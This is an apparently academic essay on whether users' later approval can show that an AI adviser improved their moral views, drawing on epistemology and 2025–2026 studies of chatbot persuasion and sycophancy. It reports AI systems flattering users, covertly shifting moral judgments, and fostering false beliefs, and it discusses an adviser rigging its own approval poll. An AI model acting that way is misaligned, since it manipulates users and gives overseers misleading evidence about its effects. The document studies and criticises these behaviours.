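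Whether the poll can count against the adviser depends on what the adviser knows about its respondents. It can if the adviser expects some regret and would count that regret against itself, but not if the adviser knows from long experience that everyone it persuades is content a month later. The adviser could also guarantee a favorable result less honestly, by treating every "better" as confirmation and every "worse" as a sign that the person hasn't yet understood, or by hearing only from people who are still talking to it. Titelbaum has a similar example from *Star Wars*. Luke plans to confront his father, Darth Vader, to find out whether there is still good in him. If there is, Luke will learn it, and if there isn't, Vader will kill him, so Luke will never be justified in believing that no good is left. Titelbaum excludes the case because a dead investigator loses all his justified beliefs.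 An adviser whose disappointed users leave would get a similarly one-sided record, but it would still be able to cite that record.

The remaining requirement is that the adviser know a good change would leave it justified. Here Titelbaum's argument counts against anyone who defends a poll whose result is predictable. If 100 predictable yeses could justify belief in *p*, an adviser who knew this could set up a no-lose investigation whenever it liked. No sound theory of justification allows that, so 100 predictable yeses can't justify belief in *p*.

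The definition has a gap because it concerns only what the investigator knows. Titelbaum gives the example of someone who drills for oil at a spot where oil lies just below the surface. The drilling is bound to succeed, but it is still a good investigation because the driller doesn't know that, and a dry hole would have counted against him. An adviser who has no idea how people will answer is in the same position. Because of that ignorance, the poll meets Titelbaum's standard even if all 100 people were bound to say yes. A poll also meets the standard, though only just, if the adviser expects two or three regrets in 100. The definition is yes-or-no, so it doesn't measure how much such a poll is worth as evidence.

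### What one endorsement is worth

Suppose a moral change is equally likely to have been good or bad, and a respondent is 95% likely to say "better" after a good change and 90% likely to say it after a bad one. Her endorsement multiplies the odds that the change was good by the likelihood ratio, 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. This raises the probability from 50% to about 51%. If she were only 30% likely to endorse a bad change, the ratio would be about 3.2 and her endorsement would raise the probability to 76%. If endorsements are independent, five of the stronger kind would raise the probability more than 100 of the weaker kind.

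Respondents can produce the weaker figures even if their own judgment is decent. Suppose each of them repeats the adviser's verdict of "better" 85% of the time, and otherwise judges for herself and gets it right two times in three. She then says "better" with probability 0.85 + 0.15 × ⅔ = 0.95 after a good change, and 0.85 + 0.15 × ⅓ = 0.90 after a bad one. The two probabilities are close because she rarely uses her own judgment.

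On these figures, a regret is far stronger evidence than an endorsement. "Worse" is twice as likely after a bad change (10%) as after a good one (5%), so a single "worse" lowers the probability that the change was good from 50% to 33%. It takes about 13 independent endorsements to bring it back to 50%.

Approval can count against a change. Suppose 99% of people led to bad views by flattery endorse the change, compared with 90% of people led to good views by honest argument. If good and bad changes are equally likely beforehand, an endorsement lowers the probability that the change was good from 50% to about 48%. Kim describes a similar case in which a system predicts that someone will withdraw from other people, narrows what it recommends to her, and looks accurate when she does withdraw.

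When everyone is bound to say "better", the poll proves no more than asking Reid's man whether he is honest. This follows from a general rule about evidence. The probability of a claim before a test must equal the average of its probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is:

P(H) = P(H | yes) × P(yes) + P(H | no) × P(no)

In the example with 95% and 90%, a yes has a probability of 92.5% and a no 7.5%. A yes raises the original 50% to 51.4%, and a no lowers it to 33.3%. Weighted by how likely each answer is, these results average 50%. A yes can raise the probability only if a no would have lowered it. If the adviser is already certain of a yes, P(no) is zero, and hearing the yes leaves the probability unchanged.

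### From one endorsement to a hundred

Suppose all 100 people say "better", and the figures are still 95% and 90%. If their answers are independent, the ratios multiply to about 223, and the probability that the change was good rises from 50% to about 99.6%. If the answers are all copies of one answer, it rises only to about 51%.

Respondents' answers are independent, in the sense used here, if one answer tells you nothing more about the next once you know whether the change was good. People who agree because each has seen the truth for herself count as independent. So do people who mostly repeat the adviser, provided that each does so separately from the others. Each adds a little private judgment, and 100 such answers together are strong evidence. The answers are no longer independent if something makes the respondents' errors coincide. If the adviser used the same invented statistic in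 all 100 conversations and it fooled one respondent, it probably fooled the rest.

Unanimity is a warning sign that respondents copied one answer. Independent respondents would produce 100 yeses out of 100 about once in 170 polls after a good change, and about once in 38,000 after a bad one. Respondents who all copied one answer would all say yes at least nine times in ten. After a unanimous yes, someone who had thought independence and copying equally likely should be over 99% sure that the respondents were copying, and only about 51.5% confident that the change was good.

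If the respondents are independent, then on the same figures any score below 93 yeses out of 100 is evidence against the change, and 90 yeses would lower the probability that it was good to 11%. An announcement that 90% of users think their moral views have improved therefore means very little unless we also know what percentage would have thought so after a change for the worse.

In section 265 of Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), someone tries to check his memory of when a train leaves by calling to mind a page of the timetable. Wittgenstein objects that the remembered page can't confirm the first memory unless it can itself be tested. He compares the attempt to buying "several copies of the morning paper" to make sure that its reports are true. The extra copies would reveal a smudge or a misprint, so the buyer would know what the paper had printed. In the same way,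 100 yeses are good evidence that the adviser's persuasion lasted a month. But unlike the extra copies, each respondent might have disagreed, and the more likely that was, the less well the comparison fits.

Between full independence and pure copying there is a standard way of estimating how much a set of answers is worth. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) derives the smaller number from the variance of an average. If each answer has variance *v*, the average of *n* independent answers has variance *v*/*n*. If any two answers have an average correlation of *r*, the variance is *v*[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]/*n*. The number of independent answers that would give the same variance is therefore

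effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 1,000 respondents and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number of independent answers is about 5. With 100 respondents it is already 4.8, so the other 900 add less than a fifth of an independent answer. However many people the adviser asks, the effective number never exceeds 1/*r*, which here is 5.

We can use the model in *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) to translate a correlation of 0.2 into a rate of copying. Each voter copies an opinion leader with some fixed probability and otherwise follows their own judgment, and the leader is exactly as good a judge as they are. Two votes are linked only when both voters copy, so the correlation is the square of the copying probability. A correlation of 0.2 therefore corresponds to copying about 45% of the time, which doesn't seem extreme for people who have just had a long talk with a persuasive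 adviser.

AI systems can be far more alike than that. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 among the errors of nine AI models used as judges. The nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and five of them would have been worth nearly 2. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same ceiling of 1/*r* independent votes for such panels. So asking eight more models whether the adviser improved people's views might add about one independent vote.

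The formula is only a rough guide to what a poll proves. *The Phases of Hierarchy* warns that the effective number doesn't determine how a majority will behave, and *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) likewise reports that groups with the same correlation can differ greatly in accuracy. The adviser's poll is a good example. Take 100 yeses, a correlation of 0.2, and the same 95% and 90%:

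- Counting the answers as 4.8 independent ones gives a probability of about 56% that the change was good.
- If there is a 20% chance that all 100 copy a single answer, and otherwise all answer independently, it is about 52%.
- If each respondent separately copies a leader 45% of the time, as in Karge's model, it is about 95%.

The last two differ so much because, when copying happens all at once or not at all, 100 yeses almost certainly mean that it happened. In Karge's model, though, more than half of the respondents are still answering for themselves, and every one of them has said yes. So to interpret the poll, the adviser needs to know how its influence spreads as well as how strong it is.

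Zach Barnett (not the Barnett who wrote about Raymond and the barometer) argues in *Belief Dependence* that when it was a foregone conclusion that two or twenty thinkers would agree, their agreement counts for no more than a single opinion. An adviser who knows that all 100 respondents will give the same answer, but not which answer, therefore gets one answer's worth of evidence from the poll, and gets none if she also knows that the answer will be "better".

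Some philosophers think that dependent opinions are worth more than this suggests. In *When experts disagree*, Coady argues that a principle of non-independence defended by Alvin Goldman is not true in general. If a respondent follows an adviser but would have dropped the adviser's view had she found serious problems with it on reflection, her continued agreement is some evidence for the view.

### Deferring to a later self

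The poll lets people's later opinions overrule their earlier ones. Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle in 1984, called Reflection, that seems to recommend exactly that. Suppose you were to learn that at some later time you will believe a claim A with confidence *r*. According to Reflection, you should have confidence *r* in A now:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r

In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995), van Fraassen defends a more general version with the example of a weather forecaster. At six in the evening, the forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain. But his own procedures will put the chance below 20% by eight the next morning, whatever data come in overnight. He should therefore revise the evening forecast.

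Suppose a man who is about to talk with the adviser thinks it 40% likely that children owe their parents no care. He has heard that everyone comes away 90% confident of it and glad to be. Reflection implies that he should already be 90% confident and could skip the conversation, which hardly anyone would advise him to do.

Philosophers have described many such cases. Maher's *Diachronic Rationality* (1992) describes a driver who will be sure, after ten drinks, that he can drive safely. Briggs's *Distorted Reflection* (2009) discusses David Christensen's imaginary drug LSQ, which makes people almost certain that they can fly by flapping their arms. Knowing that you are about to take LSQ is no reason to think that you can fly. Briggs concludes that people are bound to defer to their later opinions only if they are certain that they will learn only truths in the meantime and will respond to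 those truths in the way they now think right.

Few people can be certain of that, so Briggs adds a correction for everyone else. They should subtract the amount by which they expect the later confidence to overshoot what the evidence will support:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r − D

If the man thinks that the adviser would get him to 90% regardless of the truth about parents, and that nothing he heard would bear on that truth, the expected overshoot D is 50 points and he should stay at 40%. If he expects the arguments alone to justify 75%, and charm to account for the rest, D is 15 points, and he should move to 75% as soon as he learns where he will end up. So a person can still learn from an opinion that someone has tampered with, but only if he can estimate how much the tampering changed it.

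Van Fraassen defends the principle rather than amending it. He says that words planted by a hypnotist or dictated by a torturer don't express a person's own opinion, however much conviction they carry, so Reflection doesn't apply to them. For milder influences he appeals to integrity. A scientist finds that a dietary deficiency makes people believe in materialism, and that she will have the same deficiency for the next five years. Van Fraassen thinks she should say that, now that she knows, she will take care to change her mind only for good reasons. That may be a fair reply for a scientist with advance warning, but the adviser's 100 people had none. Van Fraassen also admits that some cases fall between hypnosis and careful thought, including tiredness, drink and infatuation. A month under the influence of a charming adviser is probably one of them.

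Memory loss is another exception, and Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, amends Reflection to allow for it. A respondent may remember that she used to believe in a duty to her father but forget the winter he spent nursing her grandmother, which had convinced her of it. Her later opinion then rests on less evidence than her earlier one. So respondents can remember both views, as a gauge cannot, but this is an advantage only if they also remember the reasons.

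Briggs's own counterexample most resembles the poll. An agnostic is considering a PhD at William James University, where all the professors hold that belief is partly a matter of will. She is 90% sure that if she goes, she will come to believe in God. Briggs points out that she might see the university as a trap that will ruin her standards of evidence, an education that will correct them, or some of each. If it is a trap, her expected conversion gives her no reason to believe in God now. If it is an education, she should defer to the opinion she expects to hold. If it is some of each, she should take that opinion into account, with a correction. A survey of contented graduates wouldn't help her decide which it is, because the university would produce contented believers in all three cases. She would learn more by sitting in on classes. Likewise, someone deciding whether to defer to the adviser's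 100 people could read the conversations and check the adviser's facts without needing a view about parents.

### If the adviser had argued the other way

Suppose the adviser also does the reverse. It takes another 100 people who think children owe their parents nothing, persuades them that children have a duty of care, and asks them the same question a month later. The two views contradict each other, so one group has moved away from the truth. The adviser can't tell which, but if 95% of each group say "better", people approve of the bad change as often as the good one, and the likelihood ratio is 1 either way.

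If 95% of one group approve and only 30% of the other, the respondents are evidently contributing something of their own. That could be insight, or it could be a prejudice they all grew up with and the adviser failed to shift. If it is a prejudice, it needs examining, but the adviser has at least not been using its own judgment to check itself.

This comparison works only if "better" means "closer to the truth". Someone who has heard only the case for the duty may understand the question better after hearing the case against it, and vice versa. Both groups could then be right to say they had improved, so equal approval would not be suspicious, but it would also not be evidence about what children owe.

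The poll therefore repeats Roxanne's bootstrapping mistake to the extent that people would have approved whichever way the adviser had pushed them. The adviser has not collected the answers that would show how far this is true.

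## What people report after an AI has moved their moral views

Researchers have used chatbots to push people toward opposite moral views and checked two weeks later whether the effect had lasted. They did not ask participants whether the change was an improvement, which they would need to do to test how much weight the adviser's poll deserves. The evidence on approval comes from other studies, in which people rated a chatbot or a conversation, usually within minutes.

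### Pushed toward strictness and toward leniency

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues gave 53 young adults in Hong Kong eight one-sentence stories of bad behaviour, such as a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class, or a manager promoting a relative who does poor work. Participants rated each story from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), talked with a chatbot for five minutes, and rated it again. For four stories, the chatbot discussed the story and tried to change the rating. For the other four, it made small talk about topics such as cats and dogs. The persuading chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5, and the researchers instructed it not to tell anyone which way it was pushing.

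Two weeks later, 47 of the 53 rated the stories once more. Their average ratings were:

| | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed toward strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Pushed toward leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Small talk only (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The top row has fewer people because the other 21 had not rated any of the stories they discussed below 5.

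The sample is small, and the design makes it hard to separate the bot's influence from regression to the mean. Someone who gives an unusually high rating once will tend to give a lower one next time, even if nobody argues with her, because chance helped make the first one high. The bot always argued toward the middle of the scale, so regression would have moved the ratings in the same direction. The bottom row of the table can't rule this out, because it averages high and low ratings together and their drifts cancel.

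Teng and colleagues address the problem in a supplement by comparing the persuaded ratings with small-talk ratings that started on the same side of 5. Within the session only the persuaded ratings moved, so the immediate effect looks real. Over the next two weeks the high small-talk ratings also fell, though nobody had argued for leniency. The persuaded ratings stayed roughly where they were, and Teng and colleagues conclude that the persuasion had lasted. But they don't report whether the persuaded ratings finished further from their starting point than the matched small-talk ratings did, as a lasting effect would require. After two weeks the shift toward leniency was only about two thirds of a point, and regression could account for a good part of it.

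The effect sizes need checking too. The largest is 2.069 standard deviations in the abstract but 2.269 in the results section. Dividing the shift by the spread of the initial ratings gives about 1.65.

After each round, participants rated how much they liked the chatbot and how convincing they found it. On average, they rated the persuading bot and the small-talk bot about the same. Teng and colleagues infer that people were unaware of the attempt to influence them. This inference is weak because they didn't ask participants whether they had noticed an attempt, and it is hard to know what someone means by calling a chat about cats and dogs convincing. Still, the ratings suggest that how much people like a chatbot is a poor guide to whether it has changed their moral views.

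The follow-up questionnaire took about three minutes and did not ask participants whether their new rating was better than the old one. Adding that question would have made it a small version of the poll. If participants had approved of both their stricter and their more lenient ratings, that would not have been suspicious in itself. The bot argued for strictness about some stories and leniency about others, and a participant may well have started out too easy on the manager and too hard on the teacher.

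Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, came closer to a two-sided test. They randomly assigned 124 people to discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of two chatbots, both built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules, such as the rule against deliberately sacrificing a bystander. The other argued for whatever would produce the most well-being overall. In ten of the dilemmas, the two approaches lead to opposite answers.

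The researchers calculated two scores from the pattern of each person's answers, one for attachment to rules and one for concern with consequences. Each bot raised the score for its own principle and left the other roughly unchanged. Immediately afterwards, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on rules and 0.98 on consequences. Two weeks later, when people answered without a chatbot, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73.

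Lyu and colleagues take this to mean that people had internalised the arguments rather than just going along with the bot. They are probably right, but they didn't ask whether people endorsed the change. If they had asked and both groups had approved equally, that would have been no evidence of who had improved, at least on the dilemmas where the principles conflict.

In their second experiment, 274 Americans responded to the dilemmas and then gave their opinions on 11 policies that the chatbots had not discussed. The rule-based bot made people more attached to rules, and the statistical analysis linked this to lower support for ten of the policies, including abortion freedom, mandatory vaccination and tougher methods of interrogating terrorists. The other bot had no comparable effect. Participants answered the policy questions soon after the conversations, so the effect on their policy views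 may have faded quickly. But a respondent who uses her other moral views to assess an adviser's advice about parents may be relying on views that the adviser has also changed.

### Thumbs up and thumbs down

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. The team also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Claude models classified the conversations using written rules.

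The rules separate conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, values or actions from those in which the user's own words indicate that this has happened. In a typical conversation of the first kind, a user asks whether she is in the wrong, the AI calls her partner toxic and tells her to leave, and she accepts the verdict. Severe cases of each kind turned up in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Sharma and colleagues then compared how often users gave such conversations a thumbs-up with the rate for all rated conversations:

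| Type of conversation | What the rules require | Thumbs-up rate |
|---|---|---|
| Could distort beliefs, values or actions | Misleading answers, or a user who hands over her judgment | Above average |
| User adopted a false belief | A false belief, and words showing conviction, action or regret | Above average |
| User's values distorted | A moral view taken from the AI, and later regret, discomfort or disavowal | Well below average |
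| User's actions distorted | An action the AI prompted, and later regret, resentment or a sense that it was out of character | Well below average |

People who had picked up false beliefs were pleased with the conversation, but people whose values had been distorted were not. This contrast comes largely from the middle column, which weakens the case for treating approval as better evidence about moral changes than about factual ones.

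A conversation counts as a case of distorted values only if the user expresses regret, discomfort or disavowal. The low approval in that row therefore shows that people who complain about an influence also tend to press thumbs-down. Sharma and colleagues attribute the low ratings to regret.

The rules are also circular in how they treat people who have no regrets. They class a change as "genuine moral learning" if the user has thought about what the AI told her and feels that her new view is authentically her own. The signs they list include relief, clarity, and saying "I've decided" instead of "you convinced me". Nearly all of the adviser's 100 contented respondents would therefore count as having learned something, whichever view of parents the adviser had talked them into.

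The search of 1.5 million conversations found no cases of distorted values. This is unsurprising, because a case counted only if the user returned to the same conversation and complained. Sharma and colleagues warn that the search may have missed cases, and they compare the problem to losing oneself in a relationship and realising it only years later.

Sharma and colleagues define distortion this way because they think people have to discover their own values. If that is right, a change that someone fully accepts on reflection may not be a distortion. But a study that uses approval to decide which changes were bad can't also test whether people approve of bad changes.

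Unlike the other rule, the rule for false beliefs requires the belief to actually be false or unfounded, whatever the user thinks of it. Users' approval clearly gave no warning of a problem in these cases. Users came to believe in surveillance plots and secret admirers, told the AI things like "you've opened my eyes", and mostly went on believing. But this row is also partly circular, in the opposite direction, because the rules count that kind of gratitude as a sign that a false belief has taken hold, and grateful users are likely to press thumbs-up. The row therefore shows that people can be misled and pleased about it, but we can't use it to compare how often misled people and others are pleased.

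Someone building the same row for moral views would need a list of false moral beliefs to check users' new opinions against. Anthropic couldn't write such a list without taking sides on questions like what children owe their parents.

The first row is probably the most informative, since neither regret nor gratitude is part of its definition. But even in that row, people who keep going back to an AI for moral verdicts presumably like getting them. A thumbs-up is also just the opinion of someone who chose to rate a conversation, not her considered judgment about how her moral views have changed.

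### Rating a flatterer

Experiments avoid some of these difficulties because researchers decide beforehand how the AI will behave. Several have tested sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter people and agree with them.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. After a single exchange with a sycophantic AI, participants were less willing to take responsibility and to repair a conflict with another person. According to the 2025 preprint of the same study, they also rated the AI's answers 9% higher in quality than those of a less flattering version, and trusted its competence and moral integrity more.

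Sometimes a person is right not to apologise, and the experiments measured only what people said they were willing to do. But if flattery generally makes people less fair to others and more satisfied with the advice, their satisfaction counts against the advice, as in the earlier example of people whom flattery had led to bad views.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found a similar preference when 200 people discussed questions such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics. They gave the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, either no special instructions or instructions to put accuracy before agreement, to be gently supportive, or to agree with nearly everything. In a separate test, a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version still had the right answer at the end 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the default version and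 9% for the version told to agree with nearly everything.

Participants preferred the other versions to the accuracy-first one, which they gave 3.66 out of 5 for respect, against 4.47 for the most agreeable version, and 3.73 for trust, against 4.26 for the default. Yet people changed their opinions in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions. They came away less confident in 14% of discussions with the accuracy-first version, compared with 4% for the default. Losing some confidence may be a good result on a contested question, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the version that most often produced it.

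Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the assistant expressed it, since the instructions changed both. A warmer assistant that disagreed just as often might have been liked as much as the flattering ones. They also measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so their results don't show that anyone knowingly preferred a wrong answer.

Approval and benefit sometimes go together. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a lasting fall in distress after one session with a chatbot that helped people rethink a breakup. Users rated their willingness to recommend it at 7.9 out of 10, while a control group gave 5.8 to an app that only asked survey questions. About 62% of the chatbot's users reported a sudden insight, compared with 19% of the control group. Such insight is close to what the adviser hopes its respondents will report.

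In other trials, people's willingness to go along with an AI was a worse guide to whether it benefited them. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) found that 75% of people who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes later reported following its advice, but their well-being did not improve. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) found that an AI designed to seek a relationship with its users put them in a better mood than one designed to avoid it, but did not improve their psychosocial health. Well-being is not the same as moral improvement, since a man who realises that he has treated his father badly may rightly feel worse. But researchers can at least ask about well-being separately from what people think of the chatbot, whereas they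 have no questionnaire that measures whether a person's moral views are correct.

### Taking the advice without the reasons

In the earlier likelihood calculation, endorsements were weak evidence because respondents mostly repeated the adviser. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) investigates whether people repeat an AI's moral advice or weigh its reasons for themselves.

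The studies used everyday dilemmas rather than trolley problems. In one dilemma, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds a stranger online who would pay $300. In the first study, 189 people in Britain read advice that GPT-4o had written in favour of either the selfish or the generous option. Half of them believed it came from a philosopher with a PhD. The advice shifted people's answers about equally under either label, even though participants considered the philosopher more reliable.

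In the second study, 490 people first asked an AI adviser some questions of their own. Half got sensible replies and half got nonsense, such as a suggestion to deal with lazy teammates through daily interpretive dance. People who got the nonsense rated the adviser far lower. But when it then gave them a sensible-sounding paragraph about the laptop or a similar dilemma, their views shifted about as much as everyone else's.

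In the third study, with 663 people, the AI always recommended the selfish option but gave good reasons, no reasons, or absurd ones (laptops are known to become sentient, and might feel underappreciated at $200). Participants answered on a scale from −50 (entirely selfish) to 50 (entirely generous). Taken together, people who read good reasons or none moved from about 25 to about 17, and good reasons worked no better than none. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points toward generosity.

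Landes and colleagues conclude that people follow a recommendation if it seems good enough, without being persuaded by the reasons for it. This partly supports Coady's point that a follower's agreement can still carry some weight. People evidently drop advice when the problem involves sentient laptops, but the study gives less reason to think they would catch an invented statistic or a subtle mistake.

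The evidence that people deferred isn't conclusive, though. The researchers added a neutral summary of the dilemma, including the two prices, to the version without reasons so that the texts would be equally long. Most people can work out why someone might prefer $300 to $200. Participants may have followed the recommendation because it drew their attention to a reason they already understood, in which case they were using their own judgment. Whether the adviser gives reasons might matter much more with a less familiar argument, such as the claim that nobody owes anything for having been born.

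The same experiments contain the best evidence in favour of the poll. In the first study, people rated the quality of the generous advice 79 out of 100 and the selfish advice 39. In the second, selfish advice changed answers more than generous advice did (by 22 points on average, compared with 15), yet people trusted the adviser less for giving it. So people did not automatically approve of whatever had moved them, and were evidently using some judgement of their own.

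That contribution may have been only the opinion they arrived with. In the third study, people leaned well toward generosity before they read any advice, and people tend to think well of advice that agrees with them. They also gave their ratings within minutes, while the old opinion was still fresh, and they rated the advice and the adviser, not the change in themselves. A month later, someone who has got used to the selfish view might find the advice for it sensible.

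### Forgetting what one used to think

People can't judge that a change in their views was for the better unless they know what they thought before. Psychologists have doubted for 50 years that people reliably know this.

In 1973 George Goethals and Richard Reckman published an experiment with American high school students on busing, the policy of transporting pupils to different schools to achieve racial integration. The students filled in a questionnaire and later discussed busing in small groups. Each group included a student whom the researchers had given arguments against the others' view. Many students changed their minds. Goethals and Reckman then asked them to recall their original answers, and warned them that their recall would be checked. The students remembered their original answers as closer to their new opinions than they had been, and many thought their views had hardly changed.

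Michael Wolfe and Todd Williams reported much the same in their 2018 paper *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*. People stated their beliefs about whether spanking is an effective way to discipline children, and in a later session read a one-sided text for or against it. Those who read a text that contradicted their beliefs were more likely to change them. When Wolfe and Williams asked everyone to recall their original beliefs, their answers were biased toward their current ones.

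People can even lose track of a moral opinion within minutes. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg showed this effect, which psychologists call choice blindness, in 2012 with a trick clipboard. They asked 160 people in Sweden how far they agreed with 12 moral statements, for example that governments should not be allowed to monitor email and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime. When a participant turned the page, glue on the back of the clipboard pulled off some of the statements and exposed others underneath. Two of the 12 were now reversed, but the participant's original marks were still beside them. When the researchers asked participants to explain their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and many argued for it fluently.

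Some of these people may have been too embarrassed to object, and an answer on a stranger's questionnaire doesn't necessarily express a deep conviction. Few of them would have defended the wrong side of a question they had argued about for years. But the adviser's respondents had no particular reason to think hard about what grown children owe their parents before the adviser raised the subject, so their old opinions may have been just as easy to lose.

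Bad memory doesn't bias the poll in one obvious direction. A respondent who believes she has always held her present view will report no change, so the adviser can't count her as a success or a failure. Another may remember a milder version of her old view and approve of a reversal that she takes for a small correction. Neither is likely to express the kind of regret that Sharma and colleagues looked for, because neither accurately remembers the view she gave up.

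The adviser could show respondents what they had said before the conversation. This would help as long as the record was accurate, which matters because the Swedish participants defended forged answers as readily as if they had been real. But the record would not bring back the reasons behind the old view. A father who has stopped hitting his children might read his own earlier defence of it and not remember why it had seemed right.

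## Whether being glad afterwards justifies the change

Suppose one of the adviser's respondents accurately remembers her old view of parents and her reasons for it, and years later is still sincerely glad that the adviser talked her out of it. Her gladness might not show that the change was good, or that the adviser was right to bring it about. Philosophers have studied this problem mostly through decisions about children, careers and medical treatment, where nobody doubts that the gladness is real.

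### Reasonable gladness about a bad choice

One evening Elizabeth Harman was trying to decide whether to work on a paper or go to the cinema. She realised that if she worked, she would be glad of it the next day, and concluded that she should work. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, defends this inference but shows how badly others of the same form can go:

1. If I do this, I'll be glad I did it.
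2. So I should do it.

A 14-year-old girl considering having a baby can predict that she will love the child and be glad she had it. The parents of a deaf baby can predict that if they refuse treatment for his deafness, they will love the deaf adult he becomes and won't wish he were someone else. A woman considering joining the Army Reserves can predict that the army will make her tough and respectful of authority, and that she will then value these traits, though she doesn't now. Harman thinks none of these predictions is a good reason to make the choice.

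By "glad" Harman means preferring what happened to what would otherwise have happened, which is not the same as feeling happy. Some failures of the inference are easy to explain. A drug might lead someone to ruin her life while keeping her unreasonably delighted with every step, or misleading evidence might convince an explorer that a worthless expedition had succeeded. The teenage mother's gladness is neither unreasonable nor based on bad evidence. She may know that things would have gone better if she had waited. But she would then have had a different child, and she doesn't want to exchange the one she has.

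Harman argues that the choice created the attachment that makes the gladness reasonable. At 20 the mother can reasonably prefer the course of events that produced her son because she loves him, but at 14 she had no son to love. The inference mistakenly treats a preference that will be reasonable later as if it were reasonable already.

This means rejecting the principle, similar to van Fraassen's Reflection, that a person should prefer something now if she reasonably expects that she will reasonably prefer it later, when she will be no worse placed to judge. Harman allows that the version for beliefs might survive, because beliefs always aim at the truth and the truth stays the same. But what people can reasonably prefer changes, because they come to love different people and become different themselves.

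The same inference leads to contradictory conclusions. If the girl waits, she will have a different child in her twenties and be glad she waited, so she could use it to prove both that she should have a baby now and that she shouldn't. Harman holds that having a baby at 14 would still be unreasonable, however glad she would be. Asking which choice would make her gladder doesn't solve the problem. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and is barely managing. A fifth would leave the whole family considerably worse off, yet Mary would be gladder to have had that child than to have sensibly decided against it, because people feel more strongly about a child they love than about a prudent decision.

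In the cinema case, Harman was glad the next day because the paper mattered more than the film, which also made working the right choice. Her gladness was therefore evidence that she had chosen well, but it didn't make the choice right. Some philosophers do hold that endorsement can make a change right. According to Harman, gladness loses its value as evidence if it comes from love for a particular person, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been.

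Both can happen after a change in moral views. One of the adviser's respondents might take a job abroad that she would once have refused for her father's sake, and meet her husband there. She can reasonably be glad she had the conversation, but her marriage is not evidence about what children owe their parents. Another might have lived by the new view for so long that she no longer recognises herself in the dutiful daughter she used to be. Either woman could be glad of the change without endorsing it, just as the teenage mother can be glad of her choice and still think it was a mistake.

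### The clown's broken legs

Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, retells a supposedly true story from the writer A. J. Liebling. An old man from the Fratellini family of clowns explained on French television why good young clowns had become so rare. When he was a child, his father, "bless him", had broken his legs so that he would walk comically, and people now disapproved of that sort of thing. Howard imagines how the father might have reasoned. His own father had broken his legs, he was glad of it, and his son would be glad too.

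The prediction was correct, but it's hard to believe that this gave him the right to do it. Howard compares the case to an example from John Rawls, in which a psychiatrist considers using shock therapy to replace a patient's philosophical belief with a different one. Afterwards the patient will accept both the new belief and the treatment. The psychiatrist justifies the treatment by saying that she will be glad of it, but his only explanation for why she will be glad is that he will have treated her. Howard calls this a bad form of bootstrapping. Like Roxanne with her fuel gauge, the psychiatrist relies on a result that he produced himself, though unlike her he isn't building up a record of successes.

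Howard nevertheless thinks Rawls dismisses the patient's later attitude too quickly. Everybody's values come from sources such as their family, their body and their luck. If the patient's new values began with a treatment but developed over time, and she can defend them on independent grounds, their origin doesn't discredit them. It would be different if the psychiatrist had simply implanted her acceptance.

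Howard's own proposal is to predict the person's attitude on every relevant path, and not only on the one that the decision-maker favours. She applies it to several cases, including that of Milo, the bored boy in the children's book *The Phantom Tollbooth*:

| Choice | Attitude if it happens | Attitude if it doesn't | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working on the paper | Glad | Sorry | Work on it |
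| Sending Milo to school | Sorry | Sorry | Undecided |
| Giving a deaf baby a cochlear implant | Glad | Glad | Undecided |
| Breaking the boy's legs | Glad, but perhaps only to cope | Glad | Don't break them |

The test doesn't compare how glad the person would be on each path, because each path would produce someone who judges by different values. Howard also doesn't share Harman's assumption, which many deaf people reject, that being deaf is worse than being able to hear. On her account, the child's predicted gladness can't settle whether to choose the implant, so his parents have to decide on other grounds. It doesn't follow that choosing the implant and declining it are both right.

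The clown would be glad on either path, so the reason for distrusting one of the attitudes decides his case. Howard borrows Jon Elster's idea of adaptive preferences, which people form when their options shrink and they unconsciously come to want what they can still have. Breaking the boy's legs would close off many of the lives open to him. His father couldn't tell beforehand whether the boy would truly value clowning or only make the best of it. The father could see this difficulty even if he thought clowning the finest profession in the world. But he could see it without considering any other future. Comparing the futures adds the point that the boy would have no complaint if his father left his legs alone.

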